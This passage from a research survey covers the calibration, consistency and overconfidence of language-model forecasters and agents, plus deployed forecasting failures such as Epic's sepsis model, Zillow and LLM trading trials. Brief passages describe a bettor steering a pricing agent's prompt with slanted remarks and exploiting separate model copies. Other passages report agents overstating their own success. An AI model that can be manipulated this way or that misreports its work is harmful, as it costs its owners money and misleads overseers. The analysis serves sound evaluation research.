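*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of topics, with questions from forecasting websites and news articles. It used ten checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to one, two wordings of the same question should get the same probability, and the probability of P times the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both.

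Their measure of inconsistency is also a guaranteed profit, but the bettor trades with a market maker whose payments depend on the logarithm of the probability. If $p$ is the forecast for an event and $q$ the forecast for its negation, the profit is

$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation give a profit of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.1 away from one, but they give a profit of 0.057, because an error of the same size matters more near zero or one.

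The threshold is still too loose for some high-stakes decisions. The earlier system that answered 0.5% for harm and 98.5% for safety would pass with a score of 0.003, even though its user could lose half a unit per action.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites and the paraphrase check on 56%. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with higher Brier scores across the models tested.

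| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "P or Q" compared with P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check looks like a useful stand-in for accuracy when outcomes are years away. The negation check is the simplest and most familiar, but its correlation with accuracy had opposite signs on the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and part of the correlation may arise only because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

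They also tried to repair the forecasts of GPT-4o mini. Their program asked the model related questions, replaced all the answers with the consistent set that the bettor would have chosen, and used the new answer to the original question as the forecast. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check used for the repair, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

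The repair guarantees a better total score over all the related questions, whatever happens, but not a better score on each one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't. The repaired pair is about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the second forecast has improved, but the first, which the user sees, has got worse. The guaranteed gain in the total is only 0.01, so the remaining errors can easily hide it.

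### From a sure loss on paper to a loss in use

Nobody could bet against the forecasts in these experiments. A bettor could collect a sure profit only from a system that must honour the prices it quotes, such as an AI agent that makes a market or sells insurance. The system's owner would lose the guaranteed rate times the amount staked. On a million dollars of bets, the owner would lose about \$2,100 at GPT-OSS-120B's average rate and about \$199,000 at Mistral Small 3.2's.

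The agent can prevent this guaranteed profit by adding a margin to its prices. If it sells each one-dollar contract for $s$ more than its stated probability and buys for $s$ less, the bettor's guaranteed profit per dollar staked falls by $s$. A one-cent margin would have removed the sure profit from GPT-OSS-120B's odds on about 94 of the 100 stock-days. It would do little against a trader who knows the odds are wrong.

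A bettor who can write part of the prompt could also exploit the effect of irrelevant remarks, by making an optimistic remark before selling a contract to the agent and a gloomy one before buying it back. If the remarks move the price by five cents and the margin is one cent each way, the bettor gains three cents per contract. The agent's owner can prevent this by keeping customers' messages away from the part of the system that sets prices.

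Most people who ask a model for a probability want advice, so they lose money only if the answer leads to a wrong decision. The size of the loss depends on the decision, as in the 1% example. An AI agent that acts for someone may not follow its own stated odds. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three small language models play games such as poker, and asked them in a separate call what they thought their opponent held. The models' actions were a best response to that belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. Correcting such an agent's stated probabilities would do little to improve its actions.

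Larger models can do much better, at least in simple problems. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's decisions fall short of those based on the correct probabilities, and splits the shortfall into wrong beliefs and poor choices given those beliefs. In the smaller version of its synthetic task, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a normalised shortfall of 0.029, of which 0.022 came from poor choices. With reasoning, the total fell to 0.005, almost all of it from wrong beliefs. For agents like this, errors in their probabilities affect their decisions, so the coherence and accuracy of their forecasts matter more.

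When many copies of a model answer questions in separate sessions, a bettor can buy a contract on a small drop from one copy and a contract on a small rise from another, then sell a contract covering both ranges to a third. Each trade looks ordinary on its own. If one company owns all three copies, it bears the sure loss. A \$100 limit per session doesn't prevent this, because losses over 10,000 sessions can still reach a million dollars. If the copies have different owners, each owner might win or lose, but together they are certain to lose. A company could protect itself by having the model price all the related contracts together and making every copy use those prices, though it would have to know in advance which contracts customers will want.

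Running more copies of the model doesn't average out its errors either. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and it gave the same answer all five times on 95% of the questions. If a thousand users ask about the same risky action and the model's usual answer understates the risk, nearly all of them get the same bad advice.

Separate conversations also weaken any regret guarantee, because a copy of the model that starts afresh can't learn from other copies' mistakes. Suppose a model's regret after $T$ rounds of one conversation is $\sqrt T$. Its regret is then 1,000 over a single conversation of a million rounds. If the same million rounds are split into 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each, its regret is 10 per conversation and 100,000 in total. An opponent who has found a weakness can use it again in every new conversation, unless the developer passes the experience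 on through shared memory or retraining.

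## Measurements of confidence in current models and agents

An agent that asks a mentor for help needs a signal for when to ask. For a language model, the obvious signal is its own confidence, which researchers measure in three ways.

One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to each answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token it could write next, so researchers can read off its probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" on a multiple-choice question. Another measure is stated confidence, the number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. The last is abstention, whether the model declines to answer or requests help when it lacks the information to answer.

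*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared answer probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar expected calibration errors, though stated confidence often did slightly better. Answer probabilities are also awkward to use because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C" in its reasoning, it gives the token "C" a very high probability, however weak the reasoning was. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, so most recent studies rely on stated confidence or abstention.

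A model can state its confidence accurately and still abstain at the wrong times. At 60% confidence, it might answer or decline, depending on what it has learned about how bad a wrong answer would be.

### Declining to answer

The company Artificial Analysis tests whether models decline factual questions that they can't answer correctly, in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

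$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures only what a model does when it does not answer correctly. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so the most accurate model is far from the best at abstaining.

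A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The small model LFM3-1.7B comes next with 8%. Another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

Which behaviour is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that answers fewer questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%.

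| Per 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 67 |
| Imaginary cautious model | 500 | 20 | 480 | 48 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, Fable 5.2 is the better choice. The cautious model is better once the penalty is more than 2.9 times the reward. If the penalty is 99 times the reward, as in the decision with the 1% threshold, both models do worse than one that never answers.

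A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be well calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is certain of 600 answers and 55% sure of each of the other 400. It gets the best net score by answering everything, with 820 answers right and 180 wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Because it never declined, its rate is 100%.

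Newer models don't always abstain better. OpenAI reduced the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). But in the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5 (72.6% against 63.6%) because it attempted more questions. It was also more accurate (67.2% against 65.4%), and the two effects cancelled out in the net score. These figures come from the earlier version of the test and aren't directly comparable with those for Fable 5.2, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

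### Confidence on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues measured stated confidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The average overconfidence was nine percentage points, but the errors varied widely.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability, so the researchers don't have to wait for outcomes or estimate frequencies from a small sample.

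The models were overconfident on the hardest version, with a margin of one year, where their stated confidence averaged 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. They were underconfident on the easiest version, with a margin of 20 years, where their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It occurs when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

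Overconfidence on hard questions can therefore offset underconfidence on easy ones. If half of a system's questions were like the hardest version and half like the easiest, it would be under seven points too confident overall, even though it would be almost 25 points too confident on the hard half.

Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, did much better on LifeEval than the others.

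| | Average stated confidence | Average correct probability | Expected calibration error | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error, at 0.025. LifeEval is a favourable case because the difficulty is visible in the question and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

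### Forecasts of real events

Prediction markets provide a harder test. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from the betting exchange Kalshi, all resolved after the models' training data ended. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concluded that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

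The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably misleading. GPT-5.2 was supposed to give the probability of "yes". It answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was almost certainly giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. The scoring then treated "no, 95% sure" as a 95% forecast of "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its figure is more reliable.

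Comparing each model's confidence in its chosen answer with its accuracy largely avoids the problem.

| Model | Average confidence in chosen answer | Correct | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

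All five models were overconfident, by 4 to 16 percentage points, and each was wrong more than 10% of the time when its stated confidence was above 90%. GPT-5.2 was no worse calibrated than Qwen3-235B, and the data don't show that longer reasoning harms calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. A developer who wants a less inflated estimate might therefore present the model's answer as someone else's.

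### Agents that judge their own work

An agent has more to get wrong than a model answering one question, because its success depends on a long series of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to real software. One copy of a model wrote the change. A second copy read it, explored the code without running it, and estimated the probability that the change was correct.

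| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Discrimination here compares the estimates for successes with those for failures, and random guessing would score 0.5. The estimates were too high and were also of little use for predicting which changes would work.

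Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better, although with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work averaged 99%. Asking several models didn't help. Before the work, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Confidence estimates made during a task were no better at warning of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so a system that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have asked even on tasks it was going to complete.

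All three models have successors. A more capable model could appear better calibrated without being any better at estimating its limits. If GPT-5.2-Codex's successor still predicted a 73% success rate on the same tasks and solved 73% of them, it would no longer be overconfident on those tasks, but it could be overconfident on harder ones.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found similar overconfidence in agents based on GPT-5.1 that shopped online, did simulated household tasks and used copies of real websites. Across three ways of asking for confidence and five sets of tasks, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and confidence was always too high.

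### How tools and long tasks affect confidence

Tools can reduce or increase a model's overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured, with and without tools, a small model's average confidence on questions it got wrong.

| Questions | No tools | Prompted to use tools | Trained to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, with search (Natural Questions) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
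| General knowledge, with search (HotpotQA) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Mathematics, with code (MATH-500) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate overall but also more confident in its remaining mistakes. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results make wrong answers look supported, while running code exposes some errors. This is plausible, but they tested search only on general knowledge and code only on mathematics, so the type of question may explain part of the difference between the tools. The model is also far smaller than the leading ones.

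Measuring an agent's calibration on each step of a long task is also not enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, gives each one a 95% chance of being right, and is perfectly calibrated on every step. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no run ever has more than one error, it succeeds 50% of the time.

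*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes comparing confidence with the final outcome at several checkpoints during a task, and reporting each checkpoint separately. Combining checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose an agent always states a 60% chance of success. At step 5 there are 100 runs, of which 70 eventually succeed. By step 40 only 25 are unfinished, and 5 of those succeed. The combined success rate is 75 out of 125, or 60%, which matches the stated confidence, but the agent is 40 points overconfident at step 40.

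Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found this kind of overconfidence late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

### Why models guess

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) made this argument, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a reason for penalising wrong answers. Developers who train or select models to do well on these tests will favour models that guess.

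If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains $p-(1-p)c$ on average by answering. It should therefore answer only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

AA-Omniscience sets $c$ to 1, so it rewards any guess with more than a 50% chance of being right. To discourage answers below 99% confidence, a test would have to deduct 99 points for each mistake. A top score on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't show that a model would be cautious when mistakes have serious consequences.

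Training on human ratings may also teach models to sound surer than they should, since people may prefer answers that sound sure. Michael et al. and Nel both suggest this explanation, but neither study tested it.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence directly. In a method from Damani and colleagues (2025), which Xuan and colleagues adapt, a model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

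$$Y-(q-Y)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Xuan and colleagues point out a weakness. A correct answer with zero confidence earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence, which can make training unstable. Their alternative gives at least one point for any correct answer and at most zero for a wrong one:

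$$\text{correct: } 1+\beta_1\big[1-(1-q)^2\big],\qquad \text{wrong: } -\beta_2 q^2.$$

This rewards honesty only if the two weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, are equal. The best confidence to state is $\beta_1p/(\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p))$, so if $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 67%. In experiments on search with three Qwen models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, training with calibration rewards cut the expected calibration error by up to 68%. Discrimination also improved, by up to 17%, so the models hadn't just lowered their stated confidence on every answer.

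These rewards concern a single answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains an agent to predict whether a whole task will succeed:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times and states, at every step, its confidence that the attempt will succeed.
2. When an attempt ends, its outcome $Y$ becomes the label for all its steps.
3. Each step with confidence $c$ earns $1-(c-Y)^2$, with small extra terms for correct formatting and for keeping confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1.
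4. Training reinforces steps from attempts that succeeded more often than the group average, and steps with better confidence scores than the average.

The calibration error of a Qwen2.5-7B agent in simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

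Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs and found that simple cues can be mistaken for self-knowledge. In two of three environments, the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence. With the effect of these cues removed, the trained confidence still carried some information about success, while the untrained confidence carried almost none.

### When an agent should ask for help

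The simplest rule is to ask a person to check whenever stated confidence is below some threshold. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the reviewing copies estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 72% of the failed changes. A company that asked an engineer to check only changes with lower estimates would have accepted all of those failures.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced that share to 45% but about doubled the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad changes, so it didn't help distinguish them. Rescaling the original estimates to match past results worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.01.

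But rescaling can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the estimates in the same order. With a discrimination of 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates would be close to the overall success rate of 35%. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence was below 90% would then ask on almost every task. That may be safe, but the engineer would have to check nearly all of its work.

Suppose instead that the agent hands over the half of its tasks with the lowest estimates. If the estimates for successes and failures follow normal curves with the same spread, the failure rate is 60% on the tasks it keeps, only slightly below the 65% for all tasks. With a discrimination of 0.85, the best that Hathidara reports for the default training on recorded runs, the failure rate on the kept tasks would be 41%.

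Hathidara's agent could hand over a task before starting it if it expects to fail. It would be less useful when a task that usually goes well starts to go wrong, which is when an agent should stop before making a mistake it can't undo.

An agent also has to notice when a request is unclear. Matsnev removed important details from half of the requests, such as the colour of an item to buy, and prompted agents to rate their uncertainty about the request separately from their confidence in the next action. The table shows how often the agents asked for the missing details.

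| Model | Online shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 70% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 73% |

Some of the higher figures came with many unnecessary questions. On household tasks, 41% of DeepSeek's requests for clarification were about instructions that were already complete, compared with 6% of GPT-5.1's. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of unclear household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 62% to 4%. A setting that works for one model or environment may therefore not work for another.

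### Rare and severe errors

Without rescaling, the smallest calibration error in these studies is 0.025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on LifeEval. That is 250 times the 0.0001 needed to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 per action in the 1% decision. Calibration studies usually group forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide, which is too coarse for a threshold of 1%.

Many models also state confidence too coarsely for decisions that depend on whether a risk is above or below 1%. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from models without reasoning training were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from reasoning models.

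Tests of a few hundred questions are also too small to show that an error rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error, drawn from the same conditions as deployment.

Most of these benchmarks also count every failure equally. A coding agent that leaves a small bug and one that deletes a customer's database both receive a zero. Confidence that predicts ordinary failures well might not predict destructive ones, especially in situations that the benchmark doesn't include.

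## Records of deployed forecasting systems

Unlike answers on a benchmark, a deployed system's forecasts are acted on, and a record of the outcome can show that forecast errors affect decisions and roughly how much harm they cause. It can't show how often this happens, because people investigate failures more than successes. It also rarely shows what a perfect forecaster would have achieved in the same position. In the cases below, the harm fell on some patients, one company and a number of traders, so none of these cases tests a system whose single mistake could be a catastrophe.

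### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. A score above the hospital's threshold alerts staff, who decide whether to examine and treat the patient.

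*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted, on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's discrimination was only 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This was far below the developer's figure, and the model's calibration was also poor. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, which comes to between 1,700 and 1,900 stays.

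Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers replied that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A model can be accurate under one definition and inaccurate under another, so a developer's figures may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases that matter to users.

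Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had better discrimination than the old one in every system, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. For each system, the researchers looked at the threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

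| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged, at most | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. If those patients are included, the model flags only about half of all cases in advance. The thresholds also differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within the next 12 hours.

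A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis. But the 2021 study appeared three years after the first version was released, and the first multicentre test of the second version took more than three years. Over 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. In Christiano's low-stakes argument, the delay before a correction has to include the time until someone checks the data and replaces the model.

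No one knows how many patients this harmed. Doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert, so a missed warning doesn't always delay treatment, and the 2026 study was not designed to measure effects on mortality.

### How clinical models lose calibration

A well-calibrated model can become less calibrated as patients or treatments change. Differences between the four health systems show how large the effect could be. In the study, 1.8% of patients developed sepsis at MetroHealth and 6.4% in Oregon. If a model is calibrated for MetroHealth and the signs of sepsis are the same in both places, then by Bayes' rule the odds of sepsis for a patient with given signs are 3.7 times as high in Oregon. A patient there with a forecast of 1% has a true risk of 3.6%. The order of the patients' scores doesn't change, so measuring discrimination would not reveal the problem.

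The same thing can happen more slowly within one hospital. If the odds of sepsis rose by a tenth each year, a forecast of 1% would correspond to an actual risk of about 1.2% after two years and 1.6% after five. A hospital that could tolerate an error of 0.2 percentage points would have to recalibrate every two years.

A hospital would also need enough data to notice that its forecasts were miscalibrated. Checking a forecast of 1% to within 0.2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 patients with that forecast. Michigan recorded about 32,600 visits in four months. If a tenth of those visits had a forecast of 1%, collecting enough data would take almost a year. For small risks, a hospital may therefore not be able to recalibrate as often as it should.

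Alerts can also distort the data. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because these are part of the study's definition of sepsis, the alert can then be counted as correct, as with the self-fulfilling forecasts in cancer care. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the four systems switched versions, which suggests that the switch did little to distort the data this way. But Wong, Currey and colleagues say that drift caused by changes in doctors' behaviour has no standard solution. Their data don't show how fast the new version drifts, because they cover only the first two to seventeen months at each site, with one overall result per site.

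### Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2018, Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes to resell. To decide how much to offer for each home, it had to forecast prices more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021.

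Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about \$304 million that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was about \$31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter. Zillow closed the programme and planned to cut a quarter of its staff. It expected to lose another \$240 million to \$265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably already agreed to buy.

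The long delay made the error expensive. At the third-quarter rate, Zillow would buy more than 19,000 homes in the six months before it learned how the first ones sold. If it overpaid by \$31,000 for each, it would lose about \$600 million on those homes.

A popular explanation for Zillow's losses is that homeowners accepted mainly the offers that were too high, as the optimiser's curse would suggest. Suppose offers are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that. The accepted offers are then too high by 4% on average, or \$16,000 for a \$400,000 home. Zillow would also lose that much without any selection by owners if it failed to foresee a 4% fall in prices.

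The record doesn't show which of these happened. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Fortune (2021) reported that the market was slowing, and that sales of homes under \$250,000 were level with the previous year in May but 23% below it in September. Selection should have caused losses from the start of the programme, so the sudden write-down suggests that the market was at least part of the cause. But rising prices could have hidden earlier overpayments. A test would need to compare the later sale prices of homes whose owners accepted an offer with those of homes whose owners declined, and Zillow's published totals don't allow that.

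### Language models trading real money

Language models have traded with real money in several recent experiments. Six models traded cryptocurrency in Alpha Arena, and ForkLog published the results in *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models bet on real events. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of cryptocurrency accounts that users funded and one model, Qwen3-235B, managed. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) includes a small trial with Gemini 3.

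| Experiment | Money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | \$10,000 for each of six models | About two weeks | Two gained, four lost 42% to 59% |
| Prediction Arena, on Kalshi | \$10,000 for each of six models | 57 days | All lost, by 16% to 31% |
| Prediction Arena, on Polymarket | Real money, same six models | One month | Average loss of 1% |
| Barton and colleagues | 3,505 users' accounts | 21 days | 16% of accounts made a profit |
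| Gu and colleagues | \$200 | 26 days | Gain of 80% |

The 80% gain is weak evidence because it depends on a few trades. Without the three best and three worst, it falls to 24%. The loss on Polymarket may be small because the models traded much less there, and one of them never traded.

Forecast errors are only one possible cause of the losses. Users in Barton and colleagues' study paid a fee of 2.3% on every trade. At that rate, an account that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would lose about half its money even if prices never moved, which is about what the median account lost.

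Some direct evidence indicates that the models misjudged their chances. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that confidence did not track performance in Alpha Arena, even though an agent's stated confidence often determines how much it bets. Correlated errors also appeared on a large scale. In Barton and colleagues' study, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. In Prediction Arena, one model lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several related bets failed together.

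Barton and colleagues also studied a second group of agents, which mostly traded with practice money at live prices. These agents borrowed to take larger positions, and if the price moved too far against them, the system closed the position at a heavy loss. The median agent held positions worth five times its stake, both in the calmest markets and in markets almost six times as volatile. Only 3.2% of positions ended in a forced closure, but these caused 74% of the gross losses, so the average result of a trade is a poor measure of the main danger.

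Before trading, some agents calculated how far the price could move before a forced closure and wrote this down. They took positions of the same size as the other agents and suffered forced closures more often (5.8% against 1.2%), perhaps because agents tended to do this calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade. In a simulation, a fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain worked better. It would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing forced closures, although the agents would still have lost money overall.

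### Why accurate forecasts can lose money

Simulations allow many more bets than live trials. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded prices and news from Polymarket in February 2026 and calculated what seven models would have earned. The models' average confidence was between 81% and 87%, but they were right only 43% to 75% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the test counted only bets in which a model had at least 60% confidence.

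Five of the seven models lost money. Gemini-3-Flash was right most often, 75% of the time, and earned 6.2%, while MiMo-V2-Flash was right 62% of the time and earned 17.6%. A correct bet on an unlikely event pays much more than one on a near certainty, so the most accurate model doesn't necessarily earn the most. Profits also shrank when the simulated bets rose from \$10 to \$1,000, because large orders use up the best prices.

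Gu and colleagues explain how profit depends on accuracy. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an event happens. Its price is $q$, the trader's forecast is $p$ and the true probability is $r$. A trader who buys $p-q$ contracts, or sells if this is negative, earns on average

$$(p-q)(r-q)=\tfrac12\big[(q-r)^2-(p-r)^2+(p-q)^2\big].$$

The first two terms in the bracket compare the squared errors of the market and the trader. The third depends only on the gap between their forecasts and is never negative. A trader who is more accurate than the market and bets in this way therefore makes a profit on average, before trading costs.

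Bets of equal size don't have this guarantee. Suppose two contracts cost 50 cents each. A trader forecasts 52% and 65%, and the true probabilities are 35% and 62%. The trader's total squared error is smaller than the market's (0.030 against 0.037), but buying one of each contract loses three cents on average. Buying in proportion to the gap between forecast and price gives the second contract 7.5 times the weight of the first and makes a profit on average.

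Profit doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate either. If a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%, a trader who buys on the forecast gains ten cents per contract on average, even though the forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the market price by only 10.

In simulations with this betting rule, Claude Fable 5 earned 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 27%, and both were more accurate than the market. One version of GPT-5.5 earned 17% even though it was less accurate than the market on average. These results suggest that newer models could do better than those in the live trials, but they come from simulated trading and assume that the bets don't move prices.

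### Weather forecasting

In Prediction Arena, 71% to 97% of each model's settled bets on Kalshi were about the weather. The models lost money on these bets even though well-calibrated weather forecasts exist, because other traders can use those forecasts too.

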